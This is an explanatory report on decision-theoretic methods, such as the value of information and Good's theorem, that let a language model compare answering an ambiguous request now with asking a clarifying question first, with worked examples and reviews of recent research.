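# Answering now or asking one more question: how a language model can compare the expected rewards

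## What choice does an assistant face when a request is unclear?

People who ask a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) for something often leave out a detail that the right answer depends on. The model can answer anyway or ask the user a question first. A question may prevent a wrong answer, but it takes up the user's time, and the reply may make no difference. One way to choose is to score how well the user would be served by an immediate answer and by an answer given after one question and its reply, subtract a penalty for asking from the second score, and take the option with the higher result. Researchers have applied this method to language models mainly since 2025, though the reasoning behind it dates from the statistics of the early 1960s.

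### Guessing, covering both readings, or asking

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give this example of an unclear request: "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" The user could mean men's or women's basketball. An assistant can guess the men's team and give one number, give a number for each team, or ask which team the user means.

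No option is always best. Berant and colleagues point out that a list of interpretations is awkward on a small screen or over a loudspeaker, while a user at a desk may prefer a longer answer to another exchange. The same user may welcome a question while driving, when a long answer is hard to take in. When the stakes are low, a guess may be good enough.

Comparing the options numerically requires four terms. The *intent* is what the user wants, which the request does not fully reveal. The *belief* is the probabilities the model gives to the possible intents, say 70% for the men's team and 30% for the women's. The *reward* is a number for how well an answer serves the intent. In the simplest case, it is 1 for the right team's total and 0 for anything else. The *penalty* for asking a question, on the same scale, represents the user's trouble in reading it and replying.

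The model should ask if the expected reward after its best question, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected reward of the best answer it could give now. Otherwise it should answer. The expected reward is an average over the possible intents, weighted by the model's belief in each. With the numbers above, guessing the men's team has an expected reward of 0.7. If the user would reply clearly and the model knows both totals, asking first has an expected reward of 1, before the penalty. The difference of 0.3 is the *value of information*, and the question is worth asking if the penalty is smaller than that. With a belief of 95% to 5%, a question could add at most 0.05.

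An answer that covers both teams would also contain the right number, whichever team the user meant. Berant and colleagues score a conversation by its accuracy, minus a penalty for each question and each word of the final answer, so the choice between this answer and a question depends on which has the smaller penalty. A longer answer scores higher than a guess when the accuracy it adds outweighs the penalty for its extra words.

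In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let the reward vary continuously rather than be all or nothing. They note that an assistant can then get a high reward without finding out the user's exact intent. For instance, an assistant that plans household chores may do nearly as well as possible without knowing several of the user's preferences.

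The model has to estimate these numbers, usually by *sampling*. A language model writes with some randomness, so ten runs on the same prompt can give ten different outputs, and the share of runs that agree can serve as a rough probability. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user and replies according to an intent that the program assigns to it. A *model judge* is a language model that scores how well an answer fits an intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use one because the assistant has no access to the true reward. Together, these tools let a program test a question before asking a real person.

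Without training for the task, an ordinary language model does not choose well between answering and asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested one on dialogues in which the user might mean any of several objects. The model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. The first figure overstates how often it sought clarification, because most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart, and only a handful asked which object the user meant.

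### Paying for information before a decision

The idea of estimating the value of a question before asking it comes from decision theory. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued by Wiley in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make subjective probability and utility (here called reward) usable on practical sampling problems, such as how large a sample a business should pay for before making a decision.

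In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalled teaching the idea to business students who knew little mathematics by drawing a tree with four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an act, and learns the truth. An assistant with an unclear request faces the same tree. It chooses a question or none, reads any reply, and gives an answer, which fits the user's intent or doesn't. To work out what an experiment is worth, one starts at the end of the tree, finds the best act for each possible result, and then averages over the results.

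In 1966, Ronald Howard of Stanford asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state the underlying theorem that if evidence is free and might change the decision, it is strictly better to wait for it. Evidence that would leave the decision the same whatever it showed is worth nothing. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace their rule for language models to both the 1961 book and Howard.

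The tree needs probabilities for the results and for the truth, and Raiffa recalled that many statisticians of the time refused to use personal judgment for either. He, Schlaifer and their students collected such judgments anyway, many from engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were too sure of themselves. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. A language model's belief about a user is the same kind of judgment, and it can be overconfident too.

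Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied expected utility to office software with LookOut, a system that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment.

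Horvitz gave each combination of action and user goal a utility between 0 and 1. Some invented numbers show how the choice follows:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

When each row is weighted by the probability that the user wants to schedule, doing nothing is best below one third, asking is best between one third and two thirds, and acting is best above that. These cut-offs depend on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying. Lowering its utility from 0.2 to 0 means LookOut should keep asking until the probability reaches three quarters. If the user is in a rush, missing out on help is worse. Lowering the utility of that outcome from 0.4 to 0.2 makes asking worthwhile once the probability reaches one quarter.

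In this scheme, Horvitz directly assigned the utility of asking as a single number for each user goal, whereas Raiffa's tree derives it from what the decision maker would do after each possible result. This shortcut does little harm for a yes-or-no offer of help, but the derivation matters for an open question about what someone wants, because it can bring many different replies.

LookOut could also hedge. If it could not determine which day an email was about, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz called this "doing less" but doing it correctly, and an answer that covers several readings of a request is a similar hedge. The options have changed little since. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that can offer help unprompted, divides the options into silence, asking, assisting and acting. A chat assistant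 that has just received a request can rarely stay silent, so it usually has to choose between answering and asking.

### Measuring uncertainty instead

Horvitz had derived his thresholds from utilities, but most language-model work before 2025 used thresholds without utilities. It usually measured how uncertain the model was and applied a *confidence threshold*, which meant the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a fixed level. Much of the work went into measuring the right kind of uncertainty. Among the exceptions, Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns, to teach a film-trivia bot when to ask its teacher for help.

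*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), which had circulated since 2023, examines this choice carefully. Take the request "Who won the US Open?" A model that answers directly might name Novak Djokovic when the user meant the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won. Asking which event the user meant helps only if the model can then name the women's champion. A model's uncertainty can come from an ambiguous request or from missing knowledge, but the user can resolve only the ambiguity. Ordinary confidence measures don't separate the two.

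Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, tries to isolate the ambiguity. The model first writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and writes ten replies to it. A smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the share of replies in each group gives a probability for each intent. The uncertainty score is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the replies split 80% to 20% between awards won and nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. For a sentence about a "trunk", which could be the back of a car or a storage chest, the split was 60% to 40%, which gives 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split. The higher score makes the trunk sentence the better candidate for a clarifying question.

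They tested the score by letting the system ask about a fixed share of requests, such as 30%, choosing those with the highest uncertainty. On factual questions with GPT-3, asking about that 30% brought 49% of the improvement from asking about everything, while a random 30% would be expected to bring 30%. So the score does find requests where a question helps, though a simpler measure, the spread of the model's sampled answers, did exactly as well in this case. Across six combinations of task and model, Intent-Sim was the best method in four at identifying the requests that a question would improve, but the margins were thin. Its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where random guessing gets 0.5.

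Better measurement of uncertainty would help, but the decision also depends on the stakes and the penalty for asking. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, asking a question subtracts 0.1, and the user's reply always leads to the right answer. The model should then ask whenever its confidence in its best guess is below 90%. If a right answer earns 10 instead, the threshold rises to 99%. Dong and colleagues used this contrast in their experiments, where a correct guess at an animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. If a right answer earns 1 but asking subtracts 0.3 because the user is in a hurry, the threshold falls to 70%.

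Using a single threshold for all requests therefore means assuming a fixed ratio between the penalty for a question and the penalty for a mistake. Horvitz remarked that thresholds people set by hand imply utilities, even if nobody writes them down. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues object that someone has to retune the threshold for each task and each penalty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that a user may correct a wrong answer without being asked, which makes the penalty for guessing smaller than a threshold allows for. Zhang and Choi recognized that the right amount of asking depends on the user and the setting, but their method ranks the requests, and someone else has to set the budget.

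Tuning can't account for whether the user's reply would change the answer. Dong and colleagues use the request "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. If only one flight has seats left, a question about departure times could remove a lot of uncertainty about the user without changing the booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's intent, on these grounds, because it can favor questions that are irrelevant to the task. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) addresses this with a prompt instructing the model to ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give.

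In one of Zhang and Choi's experiments, asking a clarifying question made the models less accurate. They gave two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, ambiguous English sentences with two possible French translations, and measured how often the model rated the intended translation as more likely. Without clarification, the rate was 50%. When the prompt included a clarifying question and a reply saying which meaning the user had in mind, the rate fell to 43.2% for the smaller version and 40.9% for the larger. Zhang and Choi attribute the drop to the models' weak grasp of translation.

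## How is the value of answering now compared with the value of asking first?

Given the belief and the rewards, the comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic. The calculation assumes that each probability in the belief matches how often users who send such a request have that intent, and that each reward matches how well the answer serves them. A real language model only approximates these values, but the exact case defines what it should approximate.

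### The two values

Write b(i) for the probability of intent i, and R(i, a) for the reward of answer a when the intent is i. The value of answering now is the expected reward of the best available answer:

V(b) = max_a Σ_i b(i) R(i, a)

The sum is the expected reward of one answer, and "max" picks the highest.

A question q can bring different replies. Each reply y has a probability P(y) and changes the belief from b to b_y. The change follows Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each intent by the chance that a user with that intent would reply this way, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The model would then give whichever answer is best under b_y. The value of asking first is the average over the replies:

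A(q) = Σ_y P(y) V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference between the two, and the net value of the question also subtracts its cost, c:

VoI(q) = A(q) − V(b)

Net(q) = VoI(q) − c

In the rule used by Dong and colleagues, the model asks the candidate question with the highest net value if that value is above zero. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose method is called REVOIR, compare the same quantities but call A(q) itself the "value of information". In their usage, a useless question has a value of information equal to the value of answering now, whereas in this report it has a value of zero.

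Suppose the user asking about Louisville's basketball championships means the men's team with probability 0.6 and the women's with probability 0.4. As before, the right team's total earns 1 and the wrong team's 0. An answer with both totals earns 0.7 in either case, after a penalty for its length. The expected rewards are 0.6 for the men's total, 0.4 for the women's and 0.7 for both, so answering now is worth 0.7.

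The model could ask "Men's or women's?" Suppose the reply names the right team 90% of the time, perhaps because the user's device sometimes mishears. The reply "men's" can come from a user who wants the men's total (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54) or from one who wants the women's and was misheard (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). The probability of getting the reply "men's" is therefore 0.58, and the probability that a user who gives it wants the men's total is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93.

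| Reply | Probability of the reply | Belief in men's | Belief in women's | Best answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Men's" | 0.58 | 0.931 | 0.069 | Men's total | 0.931 |
| "Women's" | 0.42 | 0.143 | 0.857 | Women's total | 0.857 |

After either reply, giving a single total has a higher expected reward than the 0.7 for giving both. The value of asking first is 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.857 = 0.9, so the value of information is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The model should ask if asking reduces the reward by less than that.

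A good hedge, such as the answer with both totals, makes asking less valuable. If that answer were unavailable, the best immediate answer would be a guess worth 0.6, and the same question would be worth 0.3.

### Questions that inform without helping

If there is no option to hedge and the user almost certainly means the men's team (0.95, against 0.05 for the women's), guessing the men's team is worth 0.95. The reply "men's" would raise the model's probability for the men's team to 0.994. The reply "women's" would lower it to 0.68, a large shift, but the men's team would still be the better guess. That reply is about twice as likely to come from a misheard user who wants the men's total (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) as from a correctly heard user who wants the women's (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). The model gives the same answer after either reply, so asking first is also worth 0.95 and the question adds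 0.

The question still reduces uncertainty. The entropy of the belief is 0.286 bits before the question and averages 0.171 bits after it, an information gain of 0.115 bits. The reply "women's" would raise the entropy to 0.906 bits, but it is rare enough that the average falls. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) follows the statistician Morris DeGroot in defining an uncertainty measure as one that no experiment can increase on average. With entropy, any question whose replies depend at all on the user's intent has a positive information gain, even if no reply could change the answer.

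However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain equals the value of information when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure for a user who wants to be told how likely each interpretation of their request is, but not for someone who asked about basketball and just wants a number as the answer. For the first user, every shift in the model's beliefs changes the best answer, so every informative question has some value.

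The same distinction applies to facts about the world. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 43 planning tasks in which the person giving the instructions knows facts that are missing from the records. In one, a candy maker's best possible profit is $2,800, but it would have been $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had stayed as recorded. The best blend is the same at either price, so learning the new price before planning would not recover any of the lost profit. The price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best blend, so a planner should ask about it.

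Many of the facts that change the best plan have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that doesn't change it. In a task with two vehicles, for example, an earlier return time matters for only one of them. Four leading language models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate. The gap may slightly understate their judgment, because the simulated person in these tests would answer a question about up to three objects at once, so a model could uncover a fact and its twin with one question.

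Raising the stakes also changes the value of information but not the information gain. In the first example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the hedge available, multiplying every reward by ten makes answering now worth 7 and asking first worth 9, so the value of information rises from 0.2 to 2. If asking carries a fixed penalty of 0.5, it is worthwhile only with the larger rewards. The information gain is 0.51 bits in both cases, because it depends only on the probabilities.

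In the case of 0.95 and 0.05, multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the question's value at zero, but raising just one of them can make it positive. If the reward for correctly giving the women's total rises to 10 and the other rewards stay the same, the men's total is still the best immediate answer, with an expected reward of 0.95 against 0.5. After the reply "women's", though, the expected reward is 3.21 for the women's total and 0.68 for the men's. The model would switch its answer, so the question is worth about 0.36.

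### Why the value of information is never negative

With correct beliefs and rewards, a free question can be useless but never harmful on average. To see why, take the answer that is best now and imagine giving it whatever the user replies. Averaged over the replies, its expected reward is the same as before the question, because the updated beliefs average back to the original one. In the first example, the belief in the men's team after each reply averages to 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.6. So a model that ignores the reply gets V(b). A model that picks the best answer after each reply does at least as well every time. In symbols, with E_y(a) for the expected reward of answer a after reply y:

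V(b) = max_a Σ_y P(y) E_y(a) ≤ Σ_y P(y) max_a E_y(a) = A(q)

The middle step, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

A graph shows the same thing. Let p be the probability that the user means the women's team. The expected reward is 1 − p for the men's total, p for the women's total, and 0.7 for both totals. Plotted against p, these are three straight lines, and V is the highest of them at each point. V falls from 1 to 0.7 as p goes from 0 to 0.3, stays flat until p reaches 0.7, and climbs back to 1. The maximum of straight lines is always convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. The two replies move p from 0.4 to 0.069 or to 0.857. At p = 0.4, the line joining the curve at those two points is at 0.9,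 while the curve is at 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is the value of information. The same reasoning applies to any number of intents, answers and replies because of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

Philosophers call the result Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), traces it back to Leonard Savage, who proved a form of it in 1954, and to Frank Ramsey, who sketched a version, with a similar diagram, on two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

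De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that a question has zero value exactly when some answer that is best now remains best after every possible reply. In the graph, the answer with both totals is best wherever p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If replies were right only 60% of the time, they would move p to 0.31 or 0.5. Both are inside that range, so the question would be worth nothing. At the edge of the range, two answers are tied, so even a barely informative reply has some value because it breaks the tie. If the answer can vary smoothly instead of coming from a short list, the value grows roughly with the square of the shift in belief, so small shifts are worth very little.

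A question is worthless in this sense if the reply changes nothing, but it can still be polite or build a relationship, as Tang and colleagues note in their survey of assistants that offer help unprompted. A designer who wants to count these social benefits has to add them to the rewards separately.

### What the proof needs

The beliefs the model might hold after the user's reply must average to its original belief. This holds if the model updates by Bayes' rule and the user's replies are as likely as the model expects. The condition rules out a model that would grow more confident in the men's team whatever the user said. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, which gives him good reason to decline the experiment. When a language model estimates its belief afresh from the lengthened conversation, nothing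 in its design enforces the condition.

The replies can be vague, though. Skyrms shows that the theorem doesn't require the decision maker to learn a definite fact. It also holds after an unclear remark, or even further thought, as long as the decision maker's current belief equals the average of the beliefs they expect to end up with.

The same answers must also be available after the reply, and each must be worth as much as before for any given intent. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is dry because he lit it to check. For an assistant, the condition fails if the last cheap seat sells out while it waits for the user to reply. In an example from Schwarz, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a plot summary, but the summary names the villain and spoils the novel, so it is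 better not to look. Schwarz's three other counterexamples, in which somebody has arranged the rewards by predicting what the decision maker will do, matter more to decision theorists than to people booking flights.

A language model writes a few candidate answers and picks the best, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it writes different candidates after a reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a second result for this case. Suppose that, after any reply, the model independently writes K candidates and correctly picks the best, that each candidate comes within ε of the best possible reward with probability at least 1 − δ, and that rewards span a range of D. Then sampling lowers the average reward by at most ε + (D − ε)δ^K. If the question's value, calculated as if the model always gave the best possible answer, is greater than this, asking first beats even the best possible immediate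 answer, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the bound is about 0.34 for one candidate and 0.05 for five. A question worth 0.2 is above the bound for five candidates, so the result guarantees that it helps. With only one candidate, the question might still help, but the result doesn't guarantee it.

Finally, the model has to adapt its answer sensibly to the reply. If it would give the same answer whatever the reply, asking doesn't change the expected reward. If it follows every reply to the letter, asking can lower the expected reward. In the case of 0.95 and 0.05, a model that always gives the total for the team named in the reply is right 90% of the time, while a model that never asks is right 95% of the time. The question is therefore worth −0.05 to the first model, before subtracting any penalty for asking. *Value of Information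 under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for a cautious agent that works with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Free information can harm an agent that must act on it, and the harm disappears if the agent can ignore it.

### Never worse than answering at once

The comparison so far covers a single question, but in practice the model repeats it after each reply and may ask several questions before it answers. Each comparison assumes that the model will answer after the next reply. One might worry that this mistake adds up, and that a series of questions that each looked worthwhile could leave the user worse off than an immediate answer.

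It can't, on average, if the values are correct, and we can prove this by induction on the number of questions the model may still ask. Let W(n, b) be the expected reward under the rule, minus the penalty for further questions, when the model's belief is b and it may ask at most n more questions.

With none remaining, the model has to answer, so W(0, b) = V(b).

Now suppose that with n − 1 questions remaining the rule does at least as well as answering at once, whatever the belief. With n remaining, the model either answers, which gives V(b), or asks a question q. It asks only if A(q) − c is greater than V(b). After the reply, the rule continues with n − 1 questions, and by assumption W(n − 1, b_y) is at least V(b_y) for each reply. Averaging over the replies and subtracting the cost gives

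W(n, b) = Σ_y P(y) W(n − 1, b_y) − c ≥ A(q) − c > V(b)

So the guarantee also holds for n questions, and therefore for any number. If later questions turn out to be worthwhile, they only add to the gain calculated in the first comparison.

This is a special case of a general result about planning. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method called rollout, which starts from a simple policy, looks one step ahead, and assumes that the simple policy is used after that. On average, the resulting behavior does at least as well as the simple policy, which here is to answer at once.

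The guarantee applies to the average reward. If asking the question in the first example lowers the reward by 0.1, asking yields 0.8 on average, against 0.7 for giving both totals. But one user in ten gets the wrong team's number after taking the trouble to reply, which giving both totals would have avoided. If a wrong answer is worse than that comparison implies, the rewards should be changed. The guarantee also doesn't make the rule optimal, since the rule can overlook two questions that are useful only together.

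### An upper limit, and how people behave

No question can be worth more than learning the user's intent for certain. The value of perfect information is the expected reward if the model could always pick the best answer for the true intent, minus the value of answering now:

VPI(b) = Σ_i b(i) max_a R(i, a) − V(b)

In the first example, this limit is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If every question would burden the user by more than that, the model can answer without considering what it might ask. But the limit can be well above the gain from a real question. In the case of 0.95 and 0.05, the limit is 0.05 and the real question gains nothing.

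Health economists use the same quantities to decide which studies to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021) distinguishes the value of knowing all the uncertain quantities, the value of knowing one of them, and the value of collecting a particular set of data. For a flight request, these would correspond to the value of knowing everything the user wants, knowing only their budget, and hearing their reply to a particular question about their budget.

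The value of perfect information can also be written as *expected regret*. The regret of an answer is the gap between its reward and the best reward available for the user's true intent. Giving both totals has a regret of 0.3 whichever team the user meant, so its expected regret is 0.3, the same number as before. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) used expected regret to model when people ask for clarification.

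In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two kinds of drink, such as cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four of each. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. Participants could list everything, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. Each participant saw all four combinations of list length and uncertainty.

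Greater uncertainty multiplied the odds of asking by about five with the long list. With the short list, it had no clear effect on asking, and people listed everything more often instead. The ranges for the two estimates don't overlap (0.75 to 2.48 for the long list and −0.99 to 0.58 for the short list, in log-odds), so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

The reward table in their model has the same form as the one in the basketball example. The right partial list earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the full list earns 1 minus a penalty for its length. They estimated both the penalty and the degree of uncertainty from the participants' choices. The estimated reward for the full list was 0.89 when the list was short and 0.68 when it was long. The estimated chance that the customer wanted the less likely kind of drink was 0.17 when uncertainty was low and 0.49 when it was high.

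These estimates explain the pattern. With the short list, the full answer is the best choice at either level of uncertainty and its regret is always 0.11, so extra uncertainty doesn't make asking more valuable. With the long list, guessing is the best choice under low uncertainty, with an expected regret of 0.17. Under high uncertainty, guessing becomes too risky, so the full answer is the best choice and the regret rises to 0.32.

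The model's probability of asking a question rises smoothly with expected regret and passes one half at a regret of 0.18, which Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest could be read as the penalty for asking. They never varied that penalty, so this reading is untested. The model matched how often people asked, and it fitted the data much better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the penalty for a long answer. It did not reproduce people's tendency to choose whichever partial list matched the kind of drink mentioned last.

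The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. Its 120 participants, two of whom were excluded for failing attention checks, read scenes such as one where a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open a given cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. In other scenes a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

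Going from one possible action to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points. Going from two to three raised it by 0.03 points, with a plausible range of about 5 points in either direction. Willingness to act without asking fell at both steps, by about 26 points and then 8. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that people first decide whether they know enough to act, using something like a threshold, and only then weigh the possible actions against each other.

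If only expected regret mattered, people would be more inclined to ask with three cabinets than with two, since a random guess is wrong two thirds of the time with three and half the time with two. A third cabinet might make no difference if people ask whenever expected regret passes a threshold and two cabinets already exceed it, but this is a guess because the researchers fitted their model only to the first experiment. People were about 4.5 points more inclined to ask when mistakes were serious. In theory, uncertainty should also matter more when mistakes are serious, but it did not noticeably do so. Going from one option to two raised the inclination to ask by 21 points when mistakes were serious and 19 when they were minor.

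## How does a language model estimate the two values from samples?

Calculating the two values requires a list of intents with their probabilities, the replies that users with each intent would give, the answers available after each reply, and a reward for every pairing of answer and intent. A chat assistant starts with none of these. In the two algorithms below, a language model supplies them in response to a series of prompts, and ordinary code calculates the values. The algorithm by Dong and colleagues (January 2026) starts from a fixed list of intents. In REVOIR, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues (September 2026), the model writes the intents itself, drafts the answers and judges them.

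### Starting from a list of intents

Dong and colleagues' simplest test is a guessing game, in which the model has to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. The items on the list are both the possible intents and the possible answers. The reward needs no estimating, since a right guess earns a fixed amount and a wrong one earns nothing. A round has six steps:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and states a probability for each item on the list.
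2. It writes five yes-or-no questions.
3. For each question, it predicts the reply for every item. A single prompt contains the question and all 100 animals, and the model writes "yes", "no" or "maybe" beside each. The total belief in the animals marked "yes" is the probability of that reply.
4. For each possible reply, the program adds the question and the imagined reply to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again.
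5. The program works out each question's net value, using the best guess under each new belief.
6. If the highest net value is above zero, the model asks that question for real, and a new round begins. Otherwise it makes its best guess.

In step 4, the model estimates its new belief afresh, whereas the exact calculation uses Bayes' rule to derive it from the old belief and the predicted replies. The fresh estimate may not be consistent with either. In the first Louisville example, with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, exact updating put the probability of the men's team at 0.931 or 0.143, depending on the reply, and the question was worth 0.2. If the model overreacted to the same replies and estimated 0.97 and 0.05, it would value the question at 0.26. With overly cautious estimates of 0.8 and 0.3, it would value the question at 0.06. If the answer covering both teams were unavailable and the model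 estimated 0.55 and 0.45, the question's estimated value would be −0.05, which correct beliefs can never produce.

The wording of the prompts can also shift the estimate. In another of Dong and colleagues' tests, the assistant recommends one of three flights after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. The intents are preferences about features such as price, and the model states the probability that the user wants a lower value, wants a higher one or doesn't care. Unlike the prompt for the original belief, the prompt for the updated belief lists the three flights. The two beliefs could therefore differ even if the imagined reply contained no information.

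*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes an earlier algorithm that does not require the model to restate probabilities. The user wants one of ten similar products, such as phone cases, and each starts with the same probability. GPT-4 writes eight yes-or-no questions and marks each possible reply as consistent or inconsistent with each product's description. The user's reply eliminates the products it is inconsistent with, and the rest stay equally likely. The program asks the question with the lowest expected entropy after the reply, but it never compares asking with answering, so someone has to decide how many questions to allow.

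In that setting, the expected reward after one question would be a poor way to choose between questions. If only the right product earns a reward, a random guess succeeds 10% of the time. A question that splits the products five and five raises this to 20%, but so does one that separates a single product from the other nine, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The even split reduces expected entropy more, and it leaves fewer products on average for the next question to distinguish.

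### Writing the intents as well

Most requests don't come with a list of intents. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues quote the request "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to several film and television versions. The example below follows their procedure, with invented replies and scores.

The model first writes up to five intents as a numbered list. The prompt tells it to word each one as an explicit question and to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy. It then rates each intent from 0 to 10 for how consistent it is with the conversation, and the program divides each rating by their total to get the belief. Next, the model reads this belief and drafts the answer it would give now. Suppose the draft names Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. A model judge, which is the same language model with another prompt, scores the draft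 from 0 to 10 against each intent:

| Version the user means | Consistency score | Belief | Judge's score for the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 film | 9 | 0.45 | 8 |
| 1994 film | 6 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 1973 television film | 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1955 television version | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1959 television broadcast | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The judge takes off two points for the name the user didn't need. With the judge's scores divided by ten, the value of answering now is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.60.

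The model then drafts five questions. For each question, it plays five users in turn, one for each intent, and writes the reply that each would give:

| Question | 1947 | 1994 | 1973 | 1955 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version do you mean? | "The 1947 original" | "The 1994 remake" | "The 1973 TV film" | "The 1955 TV version" | "The 1959 broadcast" |
| Cinema or television? | "Cinema" | "Cinema" | "Television" | "Television" | "Television" |
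| The original or a remake? | "The original" | "A remake" | "A remake" | "A remake" | "A remake" |
| Do you remember anyone else in the cast? | "Natalie Wood" | "Mara Wilson" | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Do you want to know about his awards too? | "Just the name" | "Just the name" | "Just the name" | "Just the name" | "Just the name" |

After each imagined reply, the model rates the five intents again, drafts a new answer and judges it against all five. In this example, an answer scores 9 if it covers only the version the user wants, 8 if it also covers one other version, and 7 if it also covers two others. It scores 0 if it leaves out the version the user wants.

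| Reply | Probability | Belief after the reply | Versions in the new answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply to "Which version?" | 1.00 in total | 1.00 for the version named | The version named | 0.90 |
| "Cinema" | 0.75 | 1947: 0.60, 1994: 0.40 | 1947, 1994 | 0.80 |
| "Television" | 0.25 | 1973: 0.60, 1955: 0.20, 1959: 0.20 | 1973, 1955, 1959 | 0.70 |
| "The original" | 0.45 | 1947: 1.00 | 1947 | 0.90 |
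| "A remake" | 0.55 | 1994: 0.55, 1973: 0.27, 1955: 0.09, 1959: 0.09 | 1994, 1973 | 0.65 |
| "Natalie Wood" | 0.45 | 1947: 1.00 | 1947 | 0.90 |
| "Mara Wilson" | 0.30 | 1994: 1.00 | 1994 | 0.90 |
| "No" | 0.25 | Unchanged | 1947, 1994 | 0.60 |
| "Just the name" | 1.00 | Unchanged | 1947, 1994 | 0.60 |

Averaging over the replies gives the value of asking each question first: 0.90 for "Which version do you mean?", 0.825 for the question about the cast, 0.775 for cinema or television, 0.765 for the original or a remake, and 0.60 for the awards. Asking the best question is worth 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 more than answering now, so the model should ask it if the penalty is below 0.30. REVOIR doesn't penalize messages below a word limit, and these are short, so the model would ask.

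The question about the cast is worth less than its score. All three users who want a television version reply "No", so that reply shows that the user wants one of them. In the example, the model treats the failure to remember as no evidence and names the two film actors, which helps none of the three. REVOIR still gives this answer 0.60, because it averages the judge's scores using the updated belief. If the program instead scored each answer against the intent behind the simulated reply, the "No" branch would score 0 and the question's value would fall from 0.825 to 0.675. With exact updating, the two ways of scoring always give the same average, so a gap between them is a sign that the model has misread the replies.

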